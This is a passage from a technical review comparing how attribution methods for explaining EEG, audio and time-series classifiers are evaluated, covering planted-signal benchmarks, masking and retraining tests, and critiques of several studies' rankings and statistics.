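Only four methods appear in both lists, which limits how well they can test the ranking claim. Under adversarial masking, their order on images is SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, gradient, gradient × input. Kendall's tau between this order and that of the absolute versions on signals is 0 for waveforms, 0.33 for spectrograms, 0.17 for electrodes, −0.17 for time windows and 0.67 for frequencies. With the signed versions, the value for frequencies is 0. These values are weak evidence for or against transfer, because four methods can be arranged in only 24 ways and several of the ranks depend on differences of 0.002 or less.

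Comparing across inputs is also hard because each network takes only one kind of input, and the image networks are much larger than the EEG decoders. A difference between the image and EEG rows could come from the signal, the size of the network, the amount of training data or the feature unit. Even the waveform and spectrogram rows use different networks, though they share the same recordings. Separating these causes would require varying one at a time, for example by training the same convolutional design on photographs and on spectrograms and running Grad-CAM on both.

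Scores vary widely throughout. On waveforms, the absolute gradient has the best score, 0.261, with a standard deviation of 0.170, while absolute SmoothGrad scores 0.228 with a standard deviation of 0.166. The difference could still be meaningful, because standard deviations across data sets and networks mostly reflect how hard each combination is, and one method could beat the other by a small margin in every combination. Whether it did can't be determined from the averages, so the differences within each combination would be more informative.

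Hsieh and colleagues also compare their pictured examples with what experts would expect. Smooth Grad-CAM++ marks an area near the pituitary gland in a brain scan with a pituitary tumour, and SmoothGrad-squared marks the motor cortex opposite the imagined hand. These matches support the maps' plausibility but are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a decoder might also rely on distant electrodes to cancel noise. None of the study's data sets has known relevant features to check the maps against, and Hsieh and colleagues list testing on synthetic data that does among the next steps.

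## Tests in which the right answer is known

The AIM study relied on masking because its data sets don't include a list of the features that matter. Researchers who make their own data know which features matter. They can add a short burst of 10 Hz activity to simulated EEG at a chosen time and place, train a decoder to recognise it, and check whether the attribution map highlights it. In a real sound recording, someone can mark when a dog barks and use that annotation in place of a planted signal.

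A test like this avoids several problems of masking. The map's score comes from a direct comparison with the planted region, so there is no masked input that might confuse the decoder and no masking operator that might favour one attribution method. One common score is relevance mass accuracy, the share of the map's total attribution that falls inside the planted region $P$:

$$\mathrm{RMA}=\frac{\sum_{i\in P}R_i}{\sum_i R_i}$$

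An attribution map with the same value everywhere gets a score equal to the fraction of the input that $P$ covers, so a useful map must score higher.

These tests assume that the network uses what the researcher planted. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, split this into two assumptions: the network uses all of the planted information, and it uses nothing else. They argue that neither has to hold. If a decoder needs only the first half of a burst, a faithful map leaves the second half blank and scores lower on coverage. If the decoder also uses something outside the burst, a faithful map assigns some attribution there, which lowers its RMA.

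### Simulated EEG

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, compared twelve attribution methods on simulated recordings. The simulator, SEREEGA, places an artificial source in a model of the head and calculates what each electrode would record, so the data include volume conduction. Each one-second trial had 62 electrodes, sampled 250 times a second. They trained a separate convolutional decoder for each of three tasks.

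| Task | Difference between the classes | Chance | Accuracy, least noise | Accuracy, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Deflection about 60, 500 or 900 ms into the trial | 25% | 99.5% | 73.7% |
| Frequency | Burst in one of four frequency bands | 25% | 98.0% | 42.0% |
| Location | Source in the left or right half of the brain | 50% | 99.0% | 71.7% |

The timing task has a fourth class, in which the 500 ms deflection comes from a different part of the brain. The five noise levels ran from −3.5 to −23 dB, so the noise had about 2 to 200 times the signal's power.

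DeepLIFT did best overall. It put the largest share of its attribution inside the planted window in the timing and frequency tasks, with LRP and gradient × input close behind. In the location task, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM matched the planted scalp pattern best, though DeepLIFT, LRP and gradient × input still scored well.

Three methods that succeeded have nearly the same formula on ReLU networks such as these decoders, so their success is closer to one result than to three independent ones. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal credit DeepLIFT's small lead to how it handles units whose output has levelled off.

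The scoring may have helped these methods too. In a trial with a deflection at 60 ms, the decoder has to rule out the class whose deflection comes at 900 ms, so its output may be very sensitive to a change at 900 ms. Marking 900 ms on a gradient map would then be correct, but RMA counts it as an error. Tests with planted signals favor methods that measure what a feature contributed over methods that measure the effect of changing it.

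The frequency task is also an easier test than it sounds. The planted region is a stretch of time, so a map can score well by marking when the burst occurred, even if it contains no information about the burst's frequency. The bursts lasted 400 to 600 ms of a one-second trial, so a flat map would score about 0.5. In their summary, the researchers count an average above 0.55 as accurate, so it is not surprising that most methods did well. The timing task is much harder because its deflections lasted only 50 or 100 ms.

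RMA would be useless for judging location because volume conduction spreads the planted source's signal to every electrode. The researchers instead used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns are proportional. Broad maps tend to score high on this measure. For example, if the true strength is 1 at half of the electrodes and 0.5 at the rest, a flat map has a cosine similarity of 0.95. Grad-CAM may lead in this task partly because its maps are smooth. A bias toward smooth maps also affected the retraining tests on photographs.

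A method's score may fall as noise rises even if the method is no less faithful. The frequency decoder misread 58% of trials at the highest noise level, and a faithful map of a misread trial might mark the noise that caused the error.

### The EEG verdicts beside the image verdicts

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal also repeated the two randomisation checks of Adebayo and colleagues, retraining on shuffled labels and replacing the trained weights with random ones. The table compares the outcomes for four methods that appear in both studies.

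| Method | Map after randomisation, images | Map after randomisation, simulated EEG | Finding the planted signal in EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Stayed similar | Good in all three tasks |
| Guided backpropagation | Stayed similar | Stayed similar | Good for timing and frequency, poor for location |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed | Poor for timing and frequency, best for location |
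| Gradient × input | Changed only if it kept its signs | Changed | Good in all three tasks |

Two of the four results clearly carry over. Guided backpropagation failed on both photographs and EEG, and Grad-CAM passed on both. The plain gradient passed on photographs but failed on EEG, a difference that would count against the randomisation claim. In a November 2021 literature search, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal found 33 studies that explained a deep EEG network, most commonly with plain gradient maps.

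The sign of the scores may be part of the reason. Captum, one of the two software libraries used in the study, returns absolute gradients by default but keeps the signs for DeepLIFT and gradient × input. Two maps with no negative values start out more alike, particularly on the structural similarity index. This index, one of the study's two measures, compares the brightness and contrast of two images as well as their pattern. In the timing task with random weights, the gradient was among the worst methods on the index but not among those with the highest correlations. Repeating the checks with signed gradients would show how much of the failure comes from the absolute values.

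A simulated trial also resembles an image of an isolated handwritten digit, because it contains only the planted signal and noise. Yona and Greenfeld's objection therefore applies. A random network might respond to the signal too, so it isn't always wrong for its map to resemble the trained network's. The gradient's failure is then less conclusive, though the objection applies to every method and DeepLIFT's maps did change.

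Grad-CAM's timing is poor because the decoder halves the time resolution four times, leaving one value for every 16 samples, or 64 ms. Grad-CAM computes its map at that resolution and then interpolates it back to the original length. A 50 ms deflection is shorter than the interval between values, and each value depends on at least half a second of EEG. Grad-CAM maps of photographs are just as coarse, but the object in a photograph usually spans several values, so the loss of resolution matters less.

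How well Grad-CAM finds the location depends on the network's design. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal warn that many EEG networks combine all the electrodes in an early layer. The later layers then have no separate electrodes, so Grad-CAM can't produce a scalp map. Even in their own network, Grad-CAM's location score fell faster than the other methods' once the noise went beyond 19 dB.

Grad-CAM++ was the least reliable method. It was the worst at timing and one of the two worst in the frequency task, and its maps barely changed under randomisation. On photographs, it had been among the four best methods in the AIM study. Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients to weight the grids in the last convolutional layer, so it can add a grid to the map but never subtract one. This may explain why its EEG maps mostly show where the network is active, whatever the class.

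The study used one generic network design, so its ranking may not hold for others. People have still applied it to other designs. For example, *Response coupling with an auxiliary neural signal for enhancing brain signal detection* uses DeepLIFT and a form of LRP to explain EEGNet, a different, more compact decoder, on the grounds that these two methods perform best for EEG.

A newer study, *EEG-PRISM* (Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman, 2026), also used SEREEGA but tested larger networks. These were five EEG foundation models, which had already learned general patterns from thousands of hours of recordings. The study converted the maps from four attribution methods into scores for the signal's frequencies and for locations in the brain. The scores recovered the planted frequency almost perfectly, but the planted location with only 69.2% accuracy. The lower figure for location may not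 be due to the attribution methods, because many different patterns of brain activity produce the same scalp recording, and the conversion first has to estimate which of them occurred.

### Sounds with annotated events

A similar test is possible on real sound if the times of events are annotated. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks in which a network has to detect or count an event, and scores attribution maps by whether they mark the event's annotated time.

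| Data | Task | Source of the event times |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobook speech | Detect the word "little" | Software that aligns text with speech |
| AudioSet clips | Detect speech, music or dog sounds | Human annotators |
| Sequences of ten drum hits | Count the kick drums, from 0 to 5 | The program that built the sequences |

The attribution methods divide the recording into 100 ms segments, mask random blocks totaling 20%, 30% or 40% of it, and record the network's output for each of about 3,000 masked copies. They then fit a simpler surrogate model that predicts the output from the list of masked segments. The linear version is a form of LIME and uses each segment's weight as its attribution. The researchers compared it with a version of SHAP and with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees and can represent interactions between segments. They tested each surrogate with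 masked segments replaced by zeros and by noise.

Their score is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen segment from the event has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen segment from outside it. A random map therefore scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. They explained only recordings the network had classified correctly, 44 to 71 per task.

For the word "little", every combination of surrogate and mask scored almost 1, although the detector was only 82% accurate. The researchers suggest that the detector needs the whole word to distinguish it from others, so the annotation and the evidence coincide. Random forests did best on every task, presumably because segments interact.

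Masking with noise worked better for the drums, and masking with zeros worked better for all three AudioSet tasks. A single network handled those three tasks, so this difference may come from the network rather than the sounds. The choice of masking operator also changed which method ranked first on photographs. In the audio experiments, the operator is part of the attribution method rather than the test, and the annotations show which operator produced the better map, which a masking test alone cannot do.

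Bolaños and colleagues also scored the maps with a masking test, which measures how much the class score falls when the top-ranked segments are masked. They masked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the segments, and the results did not follow the annotation score at any of these levels. On the drums, SHAP ranked first in the masking test but last by the annotations.

Part of the reason may again be that SHAP's weights have signs and the random forest's importance scores don't. SHAP gives a high weight to a segment when masking it lowers the class score, which is what the masking test measures. The random forest's importance scores count changes in either direction, so its top segments include some that raise the score when masked. This would make the random forest do worse in the masking test, but it doesn't explain why the linear surrogate, whose weights also have signs, located the drums better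 than SHAP did.

The drum annotations are known to be too long. A kick drum is loudest when hit and fades quickly, but the annotation covers the whole sound, including a nearly silent tail that the network probably ignores. On this data set, keeping only the first 0.25 seconds of each annotation raised the best method's score to almost 1 and did not change the ranking of the methods. This result does not cover cases where the network relies on something outside the annotation.

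In their last experiment, they planted a false clue in acted conversations with emotion labels by adding a cough at a random point in every "happy" utterance. The network's area under the ROC curve for recognising "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943. The random forest's maps located the coughs with a score of 0.92. In one utterance, the map for the network trained with coughs peaked at the cough, while the map for a network trained on the original recordings highlighted the word "great" and gave the cough only a little weight.

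This is better evidence of faithfulness than the event tasks provide, because the network performed better when the coughs were present, which is independent evidence that it learned to use them. The map also changed when the training changed. A method that only highlights loud or unusual sounds would have marked the cough for both networks.

All the attribution methods in this benchmark work by masking, and none uses gradients. The benchmark shows that attribution maps for sound networks can accurately mark when something happened, but it can't show whether gradient methods rank in the same order on sound as they do on images.

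### Synthetic time series

Work on general time series has gone further in comparing planted evidence with masking tests. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated 70 data sets whose samples each had 50 features over 50 time steps. On top of seven kinds of background noise, they added a constant to a box of cells in samples of one class and subtracted it in samples of the other. They trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks and reported results for those with more than 95% accuracy.

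Most methods found the right time steps but marked nearly all the features at those steps as important, including the uninformative ones. When the researchers gave the same data to an ordinary image network as a 50-by-50-pixel picture, the maps picked out the box well, so the data alone don't explain the failure. The first layer of a temporal convolutional network combines all 50 features with the same weights at every time step, so the network may really be somewhat sensitive to uninformative features at important moments. Ismail and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open. Many EEG decoders combine electrodes in a similar way, which is a reason to trust their maps more about timing than about scalp location.

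The proposed remedy scores time and features separately. It masks each time step and measures how much the whole attribution map changes, then does the same for each feature at the time steps that matter, and multiplies the two results. The table shows its effect on plain gradients in one type of network. The location score combines precision (the share of the marked region that is inside the box) with recall (the share of the box that is marked), and higher is better. The masking figure is the area under the accuracy curve, so lower is better.

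| Method | Location, fixed box | Masking, fixed box | Location, moving box | Masking, moving box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 64.9 | 0.225 | 95.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 64.0 | 0.241 | 92.9 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 68.3 | 0.288 | 94.1 |
| Gradient, rescaled in two steps | 0.399 | 62.2 | 0.335 | 84.0 |

The rescaled gradient scores best on both measures, but the other three methods rank differently on each. With the fixed box, SmoothGrad has the best masking figure of the three and the worst location score, while DeepSHAP has the reverse. In most of the study's experiments, the methods with the steepest loss of accuracy had the lowest precision and recall. Unfamiliar inputs are unlikely to explain this mismatch, because the study masked cells by replacing them with new draws from the original background noise.

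Low recall is weak evidence against a map here, because the box contains far more information than accurate classification requires. Suppose the constant is 1 and the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 1. A network that sums $n$ cells of a fixed box has an accuracy of $\Phi(\sqrt n)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One cell gives 84% and three give 96%, while the larger fixed box holds at least 875 cells. A trained network probably uses many more than three, but an accuracy above 95% doesn't show that it uses every cell in the box.

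Low precision can also be misleading when the background noise is correlated over time, although it looks more damaging. In one of the seven kinds of noise, each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise with a variance of 1, which gives a total noise variance of 5.3. A network can reduce the noise variance of the first value inside the box to 1 by subtracting 0.9 times the value just before the box. A faithful map has to mark the cell that holds this earlier value, which works like a suppressor electrode.

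Turbé and colleagues add that a constant shift is too simple, since a network can detect it from the average without learning anything about time. In their own data, each sample has six channels of 500 time steps. Two randomly chosen channels contain a short sine wave, and the network has to decide whether the two frequencies add up to at least 60. They didn't score the maps by the planted locations, because they did not want to assume that the network uses all of the planted waves and nothing else. They used a masking test with noise, and trained the networks on randomly corrupted series so that masked inputs would be familiar. These are the scores for the most-relevant-first order, where higher is better:

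| Method | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.943 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.480 | 0.659 | 0.929 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.381 | 0.626 | 0.652 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.291 | 0.335 | 0.362 |
| Random map | 0.302 | 0.312 | 0.407 |

DeepLIFT, the best of the twelve methods tested on simulated EEG, came fifth of six on all three networks. The two results are compatible because the EEG study didn't test integrated gradients or any form of SHAP.

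KernelSHAP did no better than a random map on two of the networks, although the SHAP variant for sound was well above chance. The number of feature units probably matters. A ten-second clip has only 100 segments of 100 ms, and the sound study estimated their weights from 3,000 masked copies. In the synthetic series, KernelSHAP has to estimate 3,000 scores.

The most direct comparison between location and masking scores comes from Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*. They planted a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend in series of 150 noisy values. Both classes contained the same shape, but its height or length differed between them. For each of the eight data sets, they trained two networks, computed gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion maps, and scored every map by location and by masking.

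Maps of the class with the taller or longer shape scored better on location in seven of the eight data sets, but maps of the other class scored better on masking in six. The rank correlation between the two scores of individual maps ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so a good masking score is very weak evidence that a map highlighted the planted shape.

The level shifts show how a location score can be misleading. The maps marked the points where the level changed but not the middle of the shift. For the longer shifts they scored about as badly as random maps, yet both networks classified every test series correctly. If the task is to tell a long shift from a short one, the two edges contain all the necessary information, so a map that marks only the edges may be correct.

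### When the network used something else

Researchers usually defend planted evidence by arguing that an accurate network must be using it, because nothing else distinguishes the classes. Baer (2026) states this assumption in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for building such tests, and explains that it can fail because the process that generates the data may leave other differences between the classes, which the network may learn instead.

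Such differences are easy to introduce by accident. Baer and colleagues standardised every series before training. If they did this by subtracting each series' own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation, a level shift of height 1 over 60 of the 150 values would lower the background average to −0.36 and shrink the spread of the background noise to 0.90. In the other class, a shift of height 2 would lower the average to −0.57 and shrink the spread to 0.71. A network could then use the background alone to partly tell the classes apart, and a map that highlighted the background would be faithful but score badly.

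Real recordings give more reason for caution, because a network may not use the features that experts expect. Turbé and colleagues trained networks to recognise a heart condition from 12 electrical signals. The attribution maps showed one network relying almost entirely on a single signal, although cardiologists also use others. That map would have looked incomplete if it had been compared with annotations of every signal a cardiologist would check. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* reports that visual cues bias deep networks that decode imagined hand movements, but not standard machine-learning methods. If a decoder relies on the response to the cue, a map that matches the expected motor activity is wrong.

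With synthetic data, the researcher can also check the assumption directly, because the background and the planted signal are available as separate arrays. Giving the network the background alone, or the background with only half of the signal, shows how much of the signal it needs, and both inputs are natural. If the data are standardised, the researcher has to keep the original scaling so that the background doesn't change. Swapping the backgrounds of two trials from different classes tests the other half of the assumption. If the predictions change, the network uses information outside the planted region, so attribution there is not necessarily a mistake.

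## Masking tests on trained audio and EEG networks

Researchers cannot separate the background from the relevant signal in a real recording, so they change part of the recording and observe the network's output. They have done this with compact EEG decoders, large pretrained EEG models and a network trained on machine sounds. Each team had to choose a replacement for the removed signal, and that choice strongly influenced which attribution method performed best.

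### Seven methods on three EEG tasks

In *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, Cui and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on two compact convolutional decoders, EEGNet and InterpretableCNN. The three tasks involved motor imagery, error responses and simulated driving. In the driving task, the decoder used three seconds of EEG to classify the driver as alert or drowsy. The researchers scored attribution maps for 900 to 1,100 trials per task and compared them with a random map for each trial.

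The first test, a correlation test, zeroed 100 random stretches per trial, each covering one electrode for between a tenth and a half of the trial. The second test zeroed the highest-ranked samples first and measured how the probability of the predicted class changed.

Gradient × input, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT had median correlations between 0.4 and 1, depending on the task, the network and the length of the stretch. The absolute gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation had medians mostly around 0, no better than the random map. In every condition of the second test, the first four methods brought the probability below 0.2 with less than 10% of the data removed. The other three mostly failed to find the samples that mattered.

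Cui and colleagues explain the split with a linear decoder. Zeroing a stretch of the recording lowers this decoder's score by exactly the sum of gradient × input over that stretch, so the correlation between the two is 1 whatever the decoder has learned. The sum of the plain gradient over the stretch is the sum of the decoder's weights there, which doesn't depend on the recording.

Reversing the sign of every voltage in a trial also reverses the sign of the drop in the score but leaves the gradient's total unchanged, so a correlation of $r$ becomes $-r$. Filtered EEG is roughly as likely to look like the reversed trial as the original, so the correlations should centre on zero. This is also true of the absolute gradient, even if it perfectly ranks the stretches by how strongly the decoder responds to them. A fairer test of an unsigned map would correlate it with the absolute change in the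 score.

Pixel values between 0 and 1 have no negative counterparts, so a gradient map could have a positive correlation on a photograph. This may partly explain why deconvolution beat chance on photographs but not on EEG, although Samek and colleagues also replaced pixels with random values instead of zeros.

The second test also needs caution, because gradient × input selects the few hundred samples whose removal should lower the predicted class's score most. This is close to an adversarial attack that can only set values to zero, so a steep fall may partly reflect the decoder's fragility. Scoring the reverse order as well would help, and *Toward the application of XAI methods in EEG-based systems* (2022) includes curves in both orders for electrodes and frequency bands.

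### Good averages and bad trials

Even the four better methods did much worse on some trials than on others. With the longest stretches, their correlations on motor imagery ranged from 0.6 to 1 for EEGNet and from 0.2 to 0.8 for InterpretableCNN. On the drowsiness task they stayed between 0.8 and 1.

InterpretableCNN misclassified the trial in which deleting the top-ranked electrode raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.98. The map assigned the highest attribution to electrode CP3, mainly between 0.75 and 1 second, so zeroing CP3 should have lowered the decoder's confidence in its wrong answer.

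Cui and colleagues do not identify the cause. The decoder may combine CP3 with other electrodes in a way that a sum of separate contributions can't capture. Zeroing CP3 may instead have lowered the competing classes' scores more than the score the map explained, which would raise the probability even if the map explained that score correctly. But the correlations for this trial were also low, so the map seems to have been wrong about the score as well.

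The similar-looking map that passed came from EEGNet. Zeroing its highlighted areas, 7% of the data, lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0, while zeroing its top electrode lowered it only to 0.45. A map can thus be accurate about samples and still give little idea of what would happen if an electrode failed. They advise publishing the test results for a trial next to its map, which seems right given this spread.

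One of their observations doesn't depend on setting inputs to zero. The standard version of the driving data has most eye blinks removed, and the decoders' accuracy for one driver dropped by around 0.3 on this cleaned data. In an uncleaned trial from the same driver, the map marked the blinks as evidence of alertness. The drop in accuracy independently supports the map, because the cleaning didn't use the map to choose what to remove.

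### Removing and retraining on EEG

A decoder trained without zeroed EEG may fail on it simply because the input differs from its training data. *Rethinking explanation evaluation under the retraining scheme* (2026) calls this distribution shift a major concern for tests that mask without retraining. In *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*, Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021) applied Hooker and colleagues' retraining approach to EEG.

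In one EEG study, 88 participants, 40 of them autistic, looked at photographs of happy, sad, angry and fearful faces. The researchers trained a convolutional network to identify the emotion in each photograph from 1.5 seconds of EEG. The network trained on 47 of a person's 48 trials and classified the remaining one. Its average accuracy was 93% for the autistic group and 86% for the others. The researchers then removed up to 90% of the features and retrained the network.

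They built each mask from the average map of a whole group, over all four emotions. Because the mask is the same for every trial, it holds no information about the emotion, so the retrained network can't infer the emotion from the mask's shape, the way a network can infer the class with photographs. They don't discuss this advantage. However, the experiment tests only an average. If the decoder uses different moments for anger and for happiness, a mask from the average map may fit neither.

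The results don't yield a clear ranking. SmoothGrad differed significantly from random removal at the 70% and 90% levels in both groups, and LRP at 20%. The discussion recommends SmoothGrad-squared, mainly because it is the easiest to implement, but the conclusion calls LRP and two related methods, PatternNet and Pattern-Attribution, more reliable. The two related methods extend the activation patterns of Haufe and colleagues to every unit of a network, so they are meant to show where the signal is and leave out electrodes that only cancel noise.

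Two details of the method make the comparison harder to trust. Mayor-Torres and colleagues describe the random mask as removing half of the features. If they didn't vary this share, the random mask removed fewer features than the masks it was compared with at 70% and 90%. They also define $r$ as the share of features to remove, but their formula removes features whose relevance is above $r$, so a higher $r$ would remove fewer. The study shows that retraining is practical on EEG, but it can't establish whether SmoothGrad-squared's success on photographs carries over.

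### Electrodes in EEG foundation models

The decoders discussed so far were small. In *EEG-Xplain* (September 2026), Ma and Wang applied six attribution methods to five EEG foundation models. They replaced one electrode's signal at a time with its mean and measured the average drop in the model's output. They computed the rank correlation between these drops and each electrode's average attribution, using only trials the model classified correctly and with confidence.

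On recordings of healthy and depressed people, integrated gradients reached 0.981 and 0.972 for the model CBraMod. On a second collection, of normal and abnormal clinical recordings, the result depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Integrated gradients, normal / abnormal | Occlusion, normal / abnormal | Grad-CAM, normal / abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.712 / 0.979 | 0.594 / 0.991 | 0.121 / 0.465 |
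| EEGMamba | 0.591 / 0.712 | 0.991 / 0.900 | 0.238 / 0.185 |
| LaBraM | −0.146 / 0.551 | 0.720 / 0.627 | 0.384 / 0.256 |
| EEGPT | 0.058 / 0.490 | 0.717 / 0.670 | not computable |
| BIOT | −0.350 / 0.094 | −0.412 / 0.762 | 0.653 / 0.450 |

For LaBraM and BIOT, only 5 of the 24 correlations across all six methods were significant. This may be because the electrodes are redundant. If neighbouring electrodes carry much of the same activity, masking any one of them has little effect, and the order of the 20 tiny drops is mostly noise. Publishing the size of the drops would show whether this happened. Ma and Wang instead suggest that an attribution can only be faithful if the model has learned meaningful patterns. This is less likely, because a faithful map of a poor model should still show what that model does.

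The high figures should also be read with caution because they are for average maps, which can hide individual failures like the one at CP3. The table of clinical results lists a single subject for each class, so each correlation may come from one person's recordings.

LaBraM's attributions look better in a test where the right answer is known. Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, trained the model to detect heartbeats, which leave a small electrical trace in EEG. LRP correctly assigned nearly all the relevance to the electrode closest to the heart. A map can evidently identify one dominant electrode even if its ranking of the weaker ones is unreliable. The sign of the relevance flipped between training runs while its size stayed stable, so averaging signed maps over runs could have erased the pattern.

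Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues chose LRP partly because it had done well in simulations by Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) relies on the same simulations to justify LRP for some foundation models and gradient × input for others. But those simulations used one convolutional design, and most foundation models are transformers. Integrated gradients scored 0.979 on one foundation model and 0.094 on another for the same class, so results from one EEG network are weak evidence about a different one.

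How well Grad-CAM works depends heavily on the network's design. Ma and Wang blame its poor results on transformers having no internal grid that corresponds to the scalp. In *Cortical-SSM*, Suzuki, Nagashima and Sugiura (2025) built a motor-imagery decoder that keeps the electrodes separate until near the output, and adapted Grad-CAM to it. On 100 trials from each of two data sets, their maps clearly beat random orders in both deletion and insertion tests. They did not compare Grad-CAM with other attribution methods, so the result shows only that it can work on EEG if the network keeps the electrodes separate.

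Transformers would also allow the attention masking that Poolpol and colleagues used on breast scans. A foundation model that treats each electrode's segments as separate patches could drop an electrode in the same way, without a replacement signal.

### Five time segments are too few

Ma and Wang repeated the test across time segments, using recordings of a type of epileptic discharge. Three of the models divide these recordings into only five segments. On CBraMod, four methods reached a correlation of 0.8. However, five segments have just 120 possible orders, and 16 of them correlate with a given order at 0.8 or more in either direction, so a random map would do as well 13% of the time ($p=16/120$). The four results also aren't independent, because they all use the same reference order.

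Some of the published significance levels can't be right for so few segments. SHAP's perfect correlation on EEGMamba is marked $p<0.001$, but the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/120, or 0.017. Five of the six rank correlations published for BIOT are not multiples of 1/60, as they would have to be with nine segments and no ties.

The discharges also repeat throughout the recording. If all five segments contain discharges, the segments may matter about equally, and there is no true order to recover. Ma and Wang conclude that the maps are generally more faithful about electrodes than about time, but their comparison doesn't establish this because the electrode and time tests used different data and the time tests usually had far fewer units.

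### Machine sounds in five frequency bands

Buck and colleagues ran the closest equivalent for sound, on a convolutional network that detects faults in 14 kinds of machine from magnitude spectrograms. The network learns only from normal recordings and scores each new recording by its distance from them. The researchers divided the spectrogram into five bands of 1,600 Hz, set each band to zero in turn, and measured how much the network's output changed. They then correlated the size of that change with the band's average attribution.

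| Method | Overall correlation | Lowest and highest machine | Machines where it ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529, 0.976 | 9 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253, 0.922 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.353, 0.949 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090, 0.751 | 2 |

The gap between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients is not meaningful. Integrated gradients' ranking depends on one machine, the grinder, and its overall figure falls to 0.46 when the grinder is excluded. The two methods also behave differently, since Grad-CAM does extremely well on toy cars but gives a result in the wrong direction on toy trains.

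The published p-values don't help interpret the correlations. SmoothGrad's correlation of 0.090 on the bandsaw has a p-value of 0.000, while integrated gradients' correlation of 0.595 on another machine has a p-value of 0.861. If both were computed from the same number of recordings, the larger correlation should have the smaller p-value.

It is also unclear which network produced the reference scores. The overview of the framework describes retraining the network after removing each band, but the detailed description of the score mentions only masking a recording and comparing the outputs with and without the mask. Most likely, the retrained networks supplied a separate set of accuracy figures, and the correlations come from the original network. If the reference scores came from retrained networks, they would describe five networks other than the one the maps explain, and part of every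 change would be due to chance variation in training.

Retraining without the lowest frequency band reduced accuracy, measured as the area under the ROC curve, from 73.5% to 63.0% on the development machines, while retraining without the highest band raised it to 76.8%. Buck and colleagues infer that a good map should play down bands whose removal does no harm. But the original network may rely heavily on misleading high-frequency noise, in which case a faithful map would have to mark that band. Their correlation avoids this mistake because it uses the size of the change in output rather than the change in accuracy.

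Another audio study tests faithfulness separately from stability. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) examines a fake-speech detector that assigns attention weights to the 13 layers of a pretrained speech network. Resampling the recordings barely changed the attention map, with an average correlation of 0.993 between versions. The researchers then removed the layers and compared the rise in error with the weights. The two matched for one of the two types of attack but not for the other. The map scores layers rather than pieces of sound, but attributions over sound could also be stable without being faithful.

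*Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), which studies networks that clean EEG, averages a deletion score, a stability score and two others into a single reliability score, so high stability could partly offset poor faithfulness. The deletion score compares zeroing the samples a map ranks highest with zeroing random ones, and sets any negative difference to 0. A random map would therefore average slightly above zero, because negative differences no longer cancel the positive ones that occur by chance.

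### When the test repeats the method

Occlusion had an advantage in the machine-sound test, as Buck and colleagues acknowledge. The test removes whole bands, just as occlusion removes small patches. If the effects of the patches simply added up, occlusion's total for a band would equal the effect of removing the band, and its correlation would be close to perfect on any network. The correlation falls below 1 mainly because the patches interact.

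The same kind of match appears in each of these tests:

| Test | Replacement for the masked signal | Method closest to the test | What scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretches of EEG, compact decoders | Zeros | Gradient × input and its relatives | Gradient × input and its relatives |
| Bands of machine sound | Zeros | Occlusion | Occlusion |
| Electrodes, foundation models, clinical data | The electrode's mean | Occlusion | Occlusion, in 8 of 10 cases |
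| Electrodes, adversarial masking | Values from a gradient-based attack | Size of the gradient | SmoothGrad-squared, tied with the absolute gradient |

The results are still informative despite this circularity. Gradient × input is guaranteed to predict the effect of zeroing inputs only in a linear decoder, so a median correlation of up to 1 in a nonlinear decoder is a real finding. Occlusion's −0.412 on BIOT shows that even a method with a built-in advantage can fail. A high score in a matched test shows that the method approximates that intervention well, but the method may not rank first under a different one.

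Even if an attribution map matches the masking results, it may be unnecessary when there are only a few units. Five extra runs of the network directly measure the effect of removing each of five frequency bands, and 22 runs do the same for 22 electrodes. Attribution methods become useful for the thousands of individual samples or time-frequency bins that would take too long to mask one at a time. A test on five bands gives little information about how well a method ranks those samples or bins.

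### Zeros and adversarial values reverse the EEG ranking

Hsieh and colleagues also tested EEGNet and InterpretableCNN on motor imagery and error responses, so their study nearly repeats that of Cui and colleagues with a second masking operator. When masking with zeros, they found the same preference, and integrated gradients ranked first for both electrodes and time windows. When masking with adversarial values, they found that integrated gradients did little better than a random map on electrodes, and the absolute gradient and its smoothed versions ranked highest. Unlike Cui and colleagues, they included a third decoder and the flicker task in their averages, and trained each decoder on one person's EEG instead of many people's. Neither difference can explain why the ranking changed between operators, because they tested both operators on the same decoders.

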